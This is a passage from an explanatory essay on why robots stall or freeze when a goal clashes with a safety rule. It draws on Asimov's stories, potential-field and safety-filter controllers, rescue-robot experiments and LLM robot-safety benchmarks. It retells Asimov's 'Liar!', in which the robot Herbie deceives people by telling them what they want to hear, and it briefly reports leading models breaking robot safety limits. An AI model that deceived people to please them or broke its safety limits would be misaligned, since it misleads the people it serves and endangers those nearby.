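This balance makes sense because, under a strict ranking, any passer-by could order a robot worth as much as a battleship to jump into a furnace, and it would have to obey. In the later novels that Clarke quotes, robots on some planets have a stronger Third Law and question any order to destroy themselves.

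*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests replacing the laws with numerical values for outcomes. In its example, an AI police officer sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim. The First Law forbids the officer to shoot the hitman, but it also forbids the officer to let him shoot the victim. Each of the two people could end up dead, wounded or unhurt, so there are nine possible outcomes. The officer compares their values to decide whether, say, to wound the hitman to save the victim. This removes the ambiguity of the word "harm", but somebody still has to choose the nine values, and two outcomes could have the same value.

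### Robots that break down

Asimov's robots also freeze in some other stories, though not always because of a clash between work and harm. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), the robot R. Geronimo freezes because police headquarters has sent it to fetch a detective, Elijah Baley, on his day off, and Baley orders it to go back. It turns away, turns round again, tries to approach him and finally stands still, vibrating all over. The novel calls this "roblock", short for robot-block. Headquarters' order is slightly stronger, and the robot slurs out more of its message. Baley considers repeating his order more forcefully, but this might damage the robot and cost him a year's pay. When he withdraws the order, the robot's voice clears at once.

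Ranking the three laws cannot settle a conflict between two orders, because both fall under the Second Law. The robot needs a further rule, such as giving priority to the more senior person or the more recent order. It would also help if the robot could report the conflict to the people who gave the orders.

Roblock is also called "mental freeze-out". In a passage quoted by Clarke, the novel describes it as a mathematical truth that someone can always set up a contradiction, however subtle the brain. This is true of orders, since anyone can tell a robot both to go and to stay. But a contradiction does not have to freeze the robot, and the same novel describes a robot that avoids freezing by choosing unpredictably between equal evils.

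Asimov dedicated *The Robots of Dawn* to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and to Joseph Engelberger, whose company built the Unimate, a real robot. Early in the novel, a robot freezes because of its orders.

Asimov had already written about a dilemma within a single law in "Liar!", which appeared ten months before "Runaround". According to SF Encyclopedia, the story introduced the First Law. The robot Herbie can read minds because of a manufacturing accident. It counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear. It tells Bogert, a mathematician, that his boss, Lanning, has resigned. When both men question it together, it says nothing, because either answer would hurt one of them.

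The psychologist Susan Calvin, whom Herbie has also deceived, takes revenge by posing a harder question. The two men want to know what went wrong when Herbie was built. Telling them would hurt their pride, because a machine would have solved a problem they couldn't, but withholding the answer would hurt them too. Calvin repeats both halves of the dilemma until Herbie screams and collapses, never to speak again.

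Both conflicting directives come from the First Law. Answering would violate its ban on injury, and staying silent would violate its ban on harmful inaction. A robot that followed a strict ranking and minimised harm would not break down. It would compare the harm of a bruised ego with that of an unanswered question and choose the smaller, or either one if they were equal. Herbie breaks down because it treats each harm as absolutely forbidden, and because Calvin won't let it stop thinking about them.

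"Escape!" fits the common account better. A company asks its thinking machine to design an interstellar engine, and the machine breaks down. Lanning suspects the solution involves people's deaths. He thinks an urgent demand for an answer could leave such a machine unable either to answer or to refuse. Under a strict ranking, the machine would refuse, because the First Law outranks the demand.

The company then gives the same problem to a rival's machine, The Brain, hoping to break that one too. Calvin tells The Brain beforehand not to get excited about deaths and to hand back any page that troubles it. It hands nothing back and designs a working ship. Calvin later realises that the crew would die during the jump through space but come back to life at the end. The first machine broke down when it reached their deaths in the equation. The Brain gave death less importance, so it could look at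 the equation again and notice that the deaths were temporary.

The first machine's directives did not really conflict, since a design existed that satisfied both the demand and the First Law, but the machine broke before finding it. This fits the claim that robots froze because they could not find a third course of action, although that machine is fictional and has no body. Calvin's remedy unsettled the Brain enough that it became a practical joker and stocked the ship with nothing but beans and milk.

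In Asimov's stories, a dilemma physically damages a robot. Calvin explains that a mild one disorders half of the robot's relays and a severe one burns out its brain permanently. In a real controller, such as an OPS5 program, two conflicting rules may make the program loop or choose badly, but they do not damage the computer, and someone can correct the rules and rerun the program.

### Clarke on judgment

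Clarke thinks the laws leave most decisions to the robot's judgment. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. This breaks the First Law if any injury counts, so Robbie has to judge that a moment's breathlessness is better than being run over. Orders require judgment too, because they may come from a child, a criminal or a decent person who doesn't understand the consequences.

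A robot can also stall because judgment takes time. If it stops to collect more information before a rescue, it may find a better plan, or it may be too late. This is usually called "paralysis by analysis", and it can happen even when the robot's rules do not conflict. In one story, robots compare groups of people only by counting them, because judging each person's talents and usefulness would take too long for them to act. The solution is a time limit, after which the robot acts on the best plan it has.

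When Asimov's robots know that they cannot save a person, they protect themselves instead of being destroyed in a rescue attempt. Clarke credits this to the robots' powers of analysis, not to the laws. A strict ranking of the laws would give the same result, because if every action leads to equal harm, the First Law rules out none of them and the choice depends on the lower laws. But Clarke is right that the robot first has to know that the person is beyond help, which it cannot work out from any ranking.

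Clarke also finds that the stories rely on laws that Asimov never listed. One is that a robot may not act unless the laws govern its actions. To follow this rule, a robot would have to detect faults in its own obedience to the laws, then report them or shut itself down. This resembles the guard circuit in which a broken wire stops the arm. A robot that shut down this way would halt because of a fault, even if none of its orders conflicted.

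Clarke concludes that Asimov's stories disprove the idea they started from, and that no set of rules can reliably control robots. The stories do show that these three laws can fail, since one clear counterexample is enough. They are weaker evidence about rules in general, because Asimov was looking for plots and a story about an obedient robot would have been hard to sell. He was relieved that the laws were ambiguous enough to supply those plots. Clarke's conclusion is more convincing for broad rules about "harm" than for narrow ones. For example, a gate switch that cuts the power to a robot arm is also a rule, and it works well because it does not depend on the arm's judgment.

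### The laws as engineering

People who wanted to build the laws into machines in the 1980s, including a writer in the magazine Creative Computing (1983), did not know how. The writer thought that existing computers had versions of only the Second and Third Laws, and not always in that order. Asimov expected people to use his laws one day, but only once robots were flexible enough to choose among different courses of behaviour, which a Unimate replaying the motions stored on its drum could not do.

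One objection is that nobody can obey the First Law. A robot surgeon, for example, could not make the first cut. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of a medicine with harmful side effects, where both giving it and withholding it could do harm. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) points out that a car that applied the law literally could not brake suddenly to avoid a collision, because its passengers might get whiplash.

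In these examples, a robot cannot obey a law that forbids every harm. If the law instead requires the least harm, the car should brake, since whiplash is better than a crash, and the surgeon should operate if the patient needs it. The medicine case is harder because the robot must compare uncertain harms, though doctors must do this too. The law lacks a way to measure harm. Minimising harm also does not settle every dispute. For example, a home robot might lock the front door because it decides that its owner is safer indoors.

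A more practical objection was that the laws are in English, which robots could not understand. Sermanet and colleagues quote roboticists who said this in 2009, and reply that language models can now take written rules as instructions. They tested this by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, various "constitutions", or lists of rules, and asking it to judge instructions in particular situations, such as one telling a recycling robot to ignore a nearby child and crush some trash. Its judgments matched people's 83.6% of the time without any rules and 85.1% of the time with the Three Laws.

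The difference is small, and the comparison is not quite fair because the model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable when it had no rules, but whether the instruction broke the rules when it had them. On a set of questions based on real injuries, the laws raised the score of another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from 90.6% to 92.0%, but lowered Gemini's from 89.7% to 87.6%. A constitution written by Gemini did better on these questions, at 94.7%. Sermanet and colleagues also had Gemini amend the Three Laws automatically, and after ten rounds its score on the full test fell to 81.5%.

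These tests show that a model can apply the laws to a single instruction, but not how it would act if two laws conflicted. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes a question about a robot stuck in Speedy's loop. Possible answers include staying in the loop and hoping the conflict resolves itself, or resolving it by examining its own programming. A robot that can consider the second answer has an advantage over Speedy, which never examines its own laws.

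A model can understand its rules and still break them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced tests that include safety limits for particular robots, such as how much force they may use. *ARC* (2026) reports that all the leading models of 2025 had violation rates of at least 30%. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested newer models on a real two-armed robot, and four out of six refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. Asimov's First Law would not have required them to refuse, since the object was not a person.

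## Real robots that stall between a goal and a hazard

Some real robots steer by balancing a pull toward a goal against a push away from hazards, as Speedy does in "Runaround", and can get stuck in much the same way. Others stall because a safety rule cuts their commands to zero, because they face two competing emergencies, or because a crowd seems to leave no gap. In most of these cases, some action would satisfy both the robot's goal and its safety rule, but the robot's method for choosing actions does not select it.

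### Pulls and pushes

In 1986 Oussama Khatib published a method for steering robots around obstacles in real time. The goal attracts the robot like a spring, and each obstacle repels it, more strongly at close range. The controller adds up these imaginary forces and moves the robot in the direction of the total. Engineers call this a *potential field* because the forces are the slopes of an imaginary landscape in which the goal is a valley and each obstacle is a hill. The calculation is quick because it needs only the robot's position and the distances to the goal and nearby obstacles. Khatib used the method to steer a PUMA, a computer-controlled arm made by Unimation, around moving obstacles.

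A hypothetical robot can only move along a line. It starts at 0, with its goal at 10 and an obstacle at 5. At position *x*, the goal pulls it forward with a force of 0.1(10 − *x*), and the obstacle pushes it back with a force of 2.8/(5 − *x*)².

| Position | Pull of goal | Push of obstacle | Robot moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 | forward |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.31 | forward |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | not at all |
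| 4 | 0.60 | 2.80 | back |

The robot stops at 3 and returns there if something shifts it slightly forward or back. Doubling the goal's pull only moves the stopping point to about 3.5, and no pull can get the robot through, because the obstacle's push grows without limit as the robot approaches.

If the robot can move only along a line, the two directives really conflict, since it cannot reach the goal without hitting the obstacle. On an open floor it could go around. Suppose the obstacle is a round post and something nudges the stationary robot 0.1 to the left. The goal now pulls it back towards the line with a sideways force of 0.01, while the post, no longer straight ahead, pushes it further left with a force of about 0.035. The push is stronger, so the robot drifts further out and slides around the post. A real robot gets small nudges all the time from uneven floors and sensor errors,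 so it would rarely stay stuck for long.

With this formula, the robot would overshoot the goal slightly and settle at about 10.8, because the post still pushes it a little there. Khatib's version avoids this by setting the push to zero beyond a chosen distance from the obstacle.

A U-shaped obstacle is harder to escape. Suppose the open end faces the robot and the goal is behind the closed end. The robot moves into the U and stops where the pull of the goal balances the push of the back wall. If a nudge moves it toward either arm of the U, that arm pushes it back to the middle. To get out, the robot has to back away against the goal's pull until it is clear of both arms, and small nudges will not move it that far.

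The directives do not conflict in either of these floor examples, by the definition used for the welding arm, because the robot could reach the goal by a route that avoids the obstacle. Like Speedy, the robot stalls because it weighs the forces only at its current position and never compares whole routes.

### Commands cut to zero

A *safety filter* handles the same problem by ranking instead of adding. One program works out the velocity that would best serve the task. The filter checks this velocity before it reaches the motors. If it is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the safe velocity that is closest to it. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, studied what happens when several robots use such filters. If *û* is the desired velocity, each robot chooses the velocity *u* that minimises

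‖*u* − *û*‖²

among the velocities that satisfy its collision-avoidance limits. The limits are absolute, while the task is only a preference.

For two robots driving straight at each other, the limit on each robot's approach speed works out as

γ(*d*² − *D*²)/(4*d*),

where *d* is the distance between them, *D* is the smallest distance allowed, and γ is a setting that controls how sharply they may close the gap. Take *D* = 1 metre, γ = 1 per second, and two robots that each want to travel at 0.3 metres per second. At a distance of 2 metres, the limit is about 0.38, so the filter does nothing. At 1.5 metres it cuts each robot's speed to 0.21, and at 1.1 metres to about 0.05. At exactly 1 metre the limit is zero. The robots creep towards the safety margin and come to rest there, while their task programs still command them to move.

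Each robot could safely move sideways and drive around the other, but the filter stops them both because it makes the smallest safe change to the desired velocity. Standing still differs from that velocity by 0.3 metres per second, while moving sideways at 0.2 metres per second differs from it by √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36.

Grover and colleagues prove that two robots with these controllers always stall if they and their goals lie on one line and each robot's goal is beyond the other robot. Making one robot head for its goal more aggressively does not prevent the stall. In the laboratory, three small wheeled robots with the same controllers got stuck, and a person had to free them. Such a stall is a deadlock, like those of the press and the warehouse robots, because each robot would continue if the other got out of its way.

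This is closer to the common account of frozen robots than anything in a Unimate. The robot has a work command and a rule against collisions, both active at once, and it would drive on without the rule. Ranking the rule above the command does not prevent the stall, because the selected action can be to stand still.

A nudge can free the robots, as it frees the robot behind the post, but Grover and colleagues warn that the robots may get stuck again. The researchers therefore designed controllers that provably get the robots out of the deadlock and on to their goals, and tested them in simulation and on real robots. The number of arrangements in which robots can get stuck grows very quickly with group size, so an engineer could not list them all in advance.

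### Letting one robot go first

Letting one robot ignore the other for a while can also end a standoff. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, used two robot arms on opposite sides of a table to place blocks in a grid. Their controller resembles a potential field more than a safety filter. Imaginary springs pull each arm towards its next block or cell and push it away from the other arm and from people's hands.

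When two arms carried blocks along crossing paths, the springs balanced near the crossing. The arms stalled after about 25 seconds and had not finished two and a half minutes into the run. To detect such stalls, each robot adds up the strengths of all the forces on it and subtracts the strength of their combined effect:

ρ = (|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …) − |*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …|.

The measure ρ is the sum of the strengths of the forces on an arm minus the strength of their combined force. If a goal pulls an arm with 10 newtons and another arm pushes it back with 10 newtons, the strengths add up to 20 newtons but the combined force is 0, so ρ is 20 newtons. ρ is 0 when an arm rests at its target with no forces on it, or when all the forces on it point the same way. The measure therefore distinguishes a stuck arm from one that has finished or is moving freely. In the experiment, a ρ above 4 newtons counted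 as a stall.

The stalled robots then choose one robot to go first. A robot gets priority if it is gripping or releasing a block close to another robot, or if it is within 6 centimetres of its target. Otherwise the choice is random, with better odds for robots that have had fewer turns. The chosen robot heads straight for its goal without avoiding the others, which suspend their tasks and only keep out of its way. In one run, the robots detected a stall at 10.87 seconds and resolved it at 10.95 seconds.

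Zhang and colleagues report no unresolved deadlocks with two real arms or with up to four simulated ones. They also write that the method reduces the probability of getting stuck from as much as 61.2 per cent to zero. The 61.2 per cent is the calculated chance that paths cross when three robots each carry a block in a straight line, not a measured failure rate. It equals the probability of getting stuck only if every crossing causes a deadlock. For two robots the figure is 28.4 per cent.

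The method relaxes the rule that protects robots from each other, but the robot with priority still avoids people. If someone rests a hand on the cell it is trying to reach, it has to wait, whatever the robots have negotiated. The designers rely on people to judge when to reach in and when to move away.

### One robot and two rescues

The best-known experiment on a robot with a dilemma took place at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot what they call a consequence engine, a simulation of itself and its surroundings that predicts the results of its possible actions. They illustrate the idea with a robot and a person who are both approaching a hole. The robot has four options, and each outcome gets a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

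| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that leaves the person least unsafe. Here it turns right and bumps into the person before she reaches the hole. A minor collision is worse for the robot than standing still, but much better for the person. Winfield and colleagues note that the rule resembles Asimov's First Law, including its ban on harmful inaction, but they do not claim that the robot is ethical in a sense a philosopher would accept.

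In the real experiment, other small robots stood in for people. The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A tracking system gave the rescuer every robot's position, while the stand-ins drove straight ahead without detecting the hole. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible actions, each for ten seconds into the future. To score so many actions, the researchers used potential functions. One favoured moving towards the rescuer's own goal. A stronger one, which applied only when danger was imminent, favoured moving towards a robot in danger.

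The rescuer avoided the hole every time when it was alone in the arena. With one stand-in present, it saved the stand-in in every run by driving close enough to trigger the stand-in's own collision avoidance, which turned the stand-in away from the hole. The rescuer then continued to its goal.

The researchers then added another stand-in, so that two were heading for the hole from equal distances. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of 33 runs:

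| Stand-ins rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

In the 14 failures, the rescuer had enough time to save one of the two stand-ins. Videos showed that it set off towards one, detected that the other was also in danger, and turned towards that one instead. Changing direction left too little time to save either. The rescuer then turned round and carried on to its original goal, so it never froze.

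The controller did not store which rescue it had begun. Every half second it chose again using only the current positions, so when the two dangers were about equal, a small change could reverse its choice. The successes were partly luck. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the simulation sometimes detected one danger earlier, which gave the rescuer a head start. In the three best runs, the rescuer finished the first rescue quickly enough to reach the other stand-in too.

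Starting afresh also had an advantage, because the frequent updates corrected the simulation's predictions as the rescuer got closer. The simulation assumed that a stand-in would keep going in a straight line, which was never quite true. A better controller would remember its target while still updating its route.

The failures came from something close to a tie between two rescues, not from a conflict between work and preventing harm, because the rescuer always put rescue ahead of its own errand. Either rescue was better than none, so a coin toss would have been good enough, provided that the robot tossed only once. Suppose a robot tosses a coin every half second to decide whether to step left or right. After ten seconds and 20 steps, it is on average only about 3.5 steps from where it started, while a robot that tosses once and sticks to the result is 20 steps away.

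Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought it should be decided on ethical rather than engineering grounds. This is reasonable if, say, one of the two is a child, but the ethical question matters less when there is no reason to prefer either one.

### Later rescue robots

Later versions changed how the robot compares its options, but none was used to rerun the experiment with a robot that commits to one rescue. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a program that ranks humans strictly above the robot. If several actions tie for best, a separate step picks the one that takes the robot closest to its goal. They proved that the program selects an action it predicts will let a human fall into the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action.

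They also simulated the dilemma on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. At each step, each of the two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. One human never fell in, but the other did about 72 per cent of the time. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, close to its goal, which left the hole between it and the second human, so hesitation was not the cause. The figure is a poor guide to real robots, because the simulated one could cross the whole grid in a single step. The result does show a limit of looking only one action ahead, since the robot did not check whether its first move would make a later rescue impossible.

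In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), Vanderelst and Winfield switched to humanoid robots that compared only a few options. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the main difference between the two designs is that the 2014 robot tested every point on a grid, while the humanoid sampled a small set. Vanderelst and Winfield expected a short list to make the robot respond faster, and they cite research suggesting that people, too, consider no more than two or three strategies at a time. The humanoid kept its companion from harm in simple tests, but with only one companion, it never had to choose between two rescues.

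*Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017), by a group of master's students in Norway, adds a rule for choosing whom to help. In its simulation, people walk around a grid that contains squares of lava. The robot helps whoever is in greater danger, and if two people are in equal danger, it helps the one who comes last in its list. This tie-break is arbitrary, but the order of the list never changes, so the robot picks the same person at every step while the tie lasts. It could still switch if the two people took turns being closer to the lava.

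The robot also made the opposite mistake of intervening when it didn't need to. It treated anyone near lava as endangered, and tried to stop one person whose path was safe. With a smaller danger zone it would have interfered less, but it might have reacted too late when someone was about to step in.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot crossing a busy hall has to predict where people will go. In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described what they called the *freezing robot problem*. When a crowd is dense enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours, even though people walk through the same crowd without trouble.

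Uncertainty about where people will walk can make a robot stall. The planner cannot tell exactly where each person will be in three seconds, so it keeps clear of a large area around each of them, and in a crowd these areas merge and block its way. Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem. For example, suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. If each is half a metre wide and they are evenly spaced, they leave three gaps of about 47 centimetres. A robot 60 centimetres wide cannot fit through any of them, even if it knows exactly where both people will walk.

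People solve this by making room. If the two people each move 20 centimetres towards the nearest wall, the middle gap widens to about 87 centimetres and the robot can get through. But a planner that predicts each person's path separately, as if the robot were not there, never finds this gap. Trautman and Krause's planner predicts the paths of the people and the robot together. It starts from where each of them would probably go alone, then gives a low probability to any combination of paths in which two of them come too close. The likely combinations include some where the people step aside a little and the robot goes between them.

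The conflict here exists only in the robot's predictions. A planner that ignores cooperation predicts that moving forward will break the rule against collisions and that stopping will fail the task. Given the same task and rule, a planner that allows for cooperation finds an action that satisfies both.

Trautman, Krause and two colleagues later tested the idea in 488 runs in a university cafeteria. With their most advanced cooperative planner, the robot did about as well as one a person steered remotely, in crowds of up to nearly 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to people nearby could not cope above 0.55 people per square metre. These figures are good evidence that modelling cooperation helps, but they measure unsafe behaviour rather than how often the robots froze.

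A robot that expects people to make way must still be able to stop, because someone looking at a phone may not step aside. With the planner, the robot starts moving and gives people a chance to respond, which a robot that waits for an empty path never does.

### Can a machine always decide in time?

In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) argued that no device can always choose between separate alternatives, such as left and right, within a fixed time limit, however long, if the choice depends on something continuous, such as a distance. The same kind of delay can occur when two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side, then both step back.

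The argument uses the donkey between two bales of hay:

1. Put one bale at 0 and the other at 1, and start the donkey at a point *x* between them. Let *A*ₜ(*x*) be its position after *t* seconds.
2. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1.
3. The donkey is a physical system, so a tiny change in where it starts makes only a tiny change in where it is after *t* seconds. In mathematical terms, *A*ₜ is continuous.
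4. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 passes through every value in between. There must therefore be some starting points from which the donkey is still between the bales after *t* seconds.

This is true for any *t*, including one long enough for the donkey to starve. The argument doesn't depend on how the donkey chooses, so it also applies to a cleverer donkey.

Giving the donkey a rule for such cases, such as going left if it cannot decide, does not solve the problem. The donkey still has to decide whether it is in such a case, which is another choice between separate alternatives that depends on something continuous. Random disturbances will tip a perfectly balanced donkey one way or the other, and Lamport agrees that they make it impossible to starve one on purpose. But a donkey could still starve by accident, because a disturbance is as likely to push it towards the point of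 balance as away from it.

How much this matters in practice depends on how quickly the hesitation ends. Suppose the donkey's distance from the midpoint grows tenfold every second. If it starts 0.05 from the midpoint, it reaches a bale in one second. From 0.005 it takes two seconds, and from 0.0005 it takes three. No time limit is long enough for every starting point, but if the starting point is random, the chance that the donkey is still undecided after *t* seconds is 10⁻ᵗ, or one in a million after six seconds.

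Computer designers faced this problem in practice. A computer has to check whether a device such as a keyboard has sent it a signal. If it checks while the signal is changing, it may read a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which some of its circuits may treat as a 0 and others as a 1. Lamport thinks some computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason before engineers understood the cause. Engineers solved the problem by making the computer wait a little longer before using the result. In well-designed circuits, the chance that the voltage is still unsettled falls exponentially with time, as in the donkey example, so a short wait makes this failure negligible compared with other faults.

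The same reasoning applies to a robot with a digital controller. Its program compares two stored numbers in a fixed time, and a rule such as "if they are equal, go left" works without difficulty. The continuous quantity enters earlier, when a sensor turns a distance into a number, and the circuits there can be made reliable enough. Lamport's principle therefore does not explain why the rescue robot failed in 14 of 33 runs. The robot reached a decision every half second, but it failed because it did not keep to one.

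The principle matters more in practice when a robot is moving. Lamport compares a driver who has to cross a railway before a train arrives with one who has to pass a tree in the middle of the road. The first driver has a deadline, and for some arrival times hesitation will leave the car on the track. The second can slow down more the closer the car's path comes to the trunk, and so can always stop before hitting it. That driver may wait there for a while, but a long wait is unlikely. Stopping works well for a robot in a corridor because it replaces a possible crash with a possible delay, but it doesn't help a rescuer when someone else is about to fall into a hole.

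### Detecting hesitation and sticking to a choice

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, catalogues the ways in which a robot can fail to make progress although it has a workable route, and calls them neuroses. The examples come from a simulated robot looking for food on a grid. Some of the patterns are:

| Pattern | What the robot does | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | Alternates between two first steps | Two routes cost almost the same, and tiny changes reverse their order |
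| Perseveration loop | Goes back and forth between two or three places | Each place looks like the best move from the other |
| Paralysis | Keeps planning but does not move | Waiting always looks slightly cheaper than either route |
| Belief incoherence | Follows two planners in turn | One planner looks a few steps ahead and the other at the whole route |
| Policy oscillation | Switches between a short, risky route and a long, safe one | The weight it gives to risk rises after a scare and then fades |
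| Exploration paralysis | Stays in the part of the map it knows | The penalty for uncertainty is too high |

A robot can get stuck in the loop without any conflict between rules, even if it has only one rule and follows it correctly. Suppose a robot always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest danger score. It starts on a square that scores 0.1, whose neighbours score 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so it moves to the 0.3 square. That square's neighbours score 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so the robot moves back to where it started, and it repeats these two moves forever.

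Paralysis fits the common account best. Howard describes a robot with a safety rule that forbids slightly risky squares, a timer that penalises detours and an energy manager that discourages starting from rest. Together, these can make waiting score very slightly better than moving each time the robot replans, so it stands still even though it has a permitted move.

A monitoring program detects paralysis by checking the last few seconds for four signs: the robot has replanned many times without moving, its predicted progress is almost zero, its sensors have detected nothing new, and the planner's scores for waiting and for the best move have stayed close. The program checks for new information because a robot that is waiting for a person to pass may be behaving sensibly. Once the program detects paralysis, the robot takes the best safe step and commits to the next few. Howard also suggests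 a small penalty for standing still that grows until the robot moves.

For flip-flops, the remedy is a margin. The robot switches to a new plan only if

*c*(new) ≤ *c*(current) − Δ,

where *c* is the expected cost of a plan and Δ is the improvement that would justify a switch. Suppose a robot is on a route that it expects to take 60 seconds, and its estimate for another route goes from 59 seconds to 61 and then to 58. Without a margin, it turns round three times. With a margin of 3 seconds it carries on, though it would still switch if the estimate for the other route fell to 50. Howard lets the robot abandon a commitment early if the current plan becomes dangerous, if a much better one appears, or if new information changes the situation.

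With a rule like this, the rescue robot would probably have saved one of the two in most of its 14 failures, since there was time to do so. The robot would sometimes stick with a slightly worse plan, but Δ limits how much worse, and this is a minor drawback when the alternative is to save nobody.

A margin for switching plans does not help a robot that is stuck in a U-shaped obstacle or held at a safety margin, because it isn't switching between plans. The paralysis detector could detect that the robot has stopped, but a few committed steps may not take it far enough to get out. The penalty for standing still should affect only the choice among actions that the safety rule already permits. If the controller simply added it to the other penalties, it could eventually outweigh the risk of hitting someone, and the robot would drive into the person it had stopped for.

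## Why a fixed repertoire contains no third option

Most of the robots that stalled in crowds or at safety margins could have carried out a suitable action, but their way of choosing missed it. A *playback robot*, which repeats positions and signals recorded during teaching, has a more basic limitation, because it may be unable to carry out the suitable action at all. A robot's *repertoire* is the set of actions, or recorded sequences, from which it can choose. A short argument about this set supports the fourth premise of the common account, that the robot could not generate another option:

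1. A controller can select only what is in its repertoire.
2. A playback robot's repertoire consists of its recorded steps.
3. So a playback robot cannot carry out an alternative that nobody recorded.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since the repertoire is whatever the controller can select. Its only substantive claim is that the repertoire doesn't grow while the robot is working. A fault can move an arm in ways outside its repertoire, as when one arm in the Japanese car factory made movements nobody had taught it. But the movements a faulty valve causes are unrelated to the task, so they could free a stuck arm only by luck.

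The same command can also have different effects in different places. Opening the fingers delivers a part when the arm is above a conveyor but discards it when the arm is above a bin. A designer can therefore get a new result from an old command by rearranging the equipment.

The second premise is right about the steps but leaves out their order. Dunne and Munson describe an arm that unloads a die-casting machine several times, then picks up a lubricating gun, sprays both halves of the die and puts the gun back. The operator records unloading and lubrication once each and sets a counter for the extra rounds of unloading. Suppose unloading takes 10 steps, lubrication takes 8, and the counter is set to six. The arm unloads six times and then runs the whole program, so 18 recorded steps produce a cycle of 78 steps.

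This flexibility doesn't help in a situation nobody planned for. The arm fetches the gun when the counter reaches its number, whether or not the die is dry. The controller stores no goal, such as keeping the die lubricated, so it can't judge whether another order would be better.

A playback robot can have a third option only if somebody planned one in advance, because it cannot perform a step that nobody recorded or put its steps in an order that nobody provided for.

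### The cold billet

Dunne and Munson's patent includes a third option. An arm takes billets, blocks of hot metal, from a furnace to a press. It should keep the press supplied, but it must not load a billet that has cooled too much. If the arm could only load the billet or hold still, the two directives would conflict whenever a billet was cold. The third option is to drop the billet into a reject chute and fetch another. The arm then obeys the rule about cold metal immediately and supplies the press one trip later.

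The mechanism is simpler than the description suggests:

1. During teaching, the operator stops the arm beside a heat detector and records a control signal in a spare bit of that step.
2. During work, a cold billet makes the detector close a relay.
3. The control signal passes through the relay and acts as an end-of-program signal.
4. Once all five axes match their recorded positions, the drum goes back to the first step.
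5. The first step requires open fingers, because the arm is about to grasp a billet at the furnace. The fingers open before the arm starts to move, and the cold billet falls into the chute.

In this arrangement, the drum holds no instruction to reject anything. The arm drops the billet because its hand must open for the next pick-up, and the billet lands in the chute because an engineer put the chute there. If a cleaner moved the chute, the arm would still drop the billet, but onto the floor. If the furnace went out, the arm would keep fetching cold billets and dropping them until somebody noticed. It would never load a cold billet or stop moving, but it would make no progress, so this too would be a stall.

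Another option is to put the cold billet back in the furnace. The drum already stores every position the arm would need, and running the first few steps in reverse would probably be enough. But the controller can only go forward or return to the beginning, so the arm cannot do this.

### Where alternatives come from

Reheating the billet would be a new sequence of known actions. Alternatives can also come from a new action or a new use for an object, or from describing the problem differently. The press deadlock, in which the gripper holds a blank and the die holds a finished part, could have a solution of each kind:

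| Source of the alternative | Example at the blocked press |
|---|---|
| New sequence of known actions | Put the blank on the spare table, unload the die, then load the blank |
| New action or new use of an object | Rest the blank on the lid of a toolbox |
| New description of the problem | Treat the job as making 500 parts by evening, and take the blank to another press |

The boundaries depend on the abilities the robot starts with. If it can already recognise any flat surface and put things on it, using the toolbox is just a new sequence of existing actions.

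Asimov's "Runaround" has an example of each. Donovan finds a new use for an object when he makes gas from oxalic acid, which the station stocks for chemical analysis. This fails because he still describes the problem as a balance between the order and the robot's self-protection. Powell finds a new description of the problem. He brings in the First Law, which had played no part in the stall, by using his own danger to move the robot. He had thought of this earlier but held back because it was so risky.

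The men finally got the selenium in a much more ordinary way, by sending Speedy to another pool. They had known of three pools from the start, but Donovan had ordered Speedy to the nearest, so going to another would have meant disobeying him. If he had simply asked for selenium and told Speedy where all three pools were, the robot could have obeyed and protected itself, provided that another pool was free of gas. By the time the men understood the problem, Speedy was no longer taking orders, so they had to get it to stop circling before they could send it elsewhere.

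### Planning a way out of the blocked press

Computers could search for new sequences of known actions while Unimates were still running programs stored on drums. In October 1970, eight months after Dunne and Munson filed their patent, *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a planning program for robot research at the Stanford Research Institute, which used it to control a mobile robot called Shakey.

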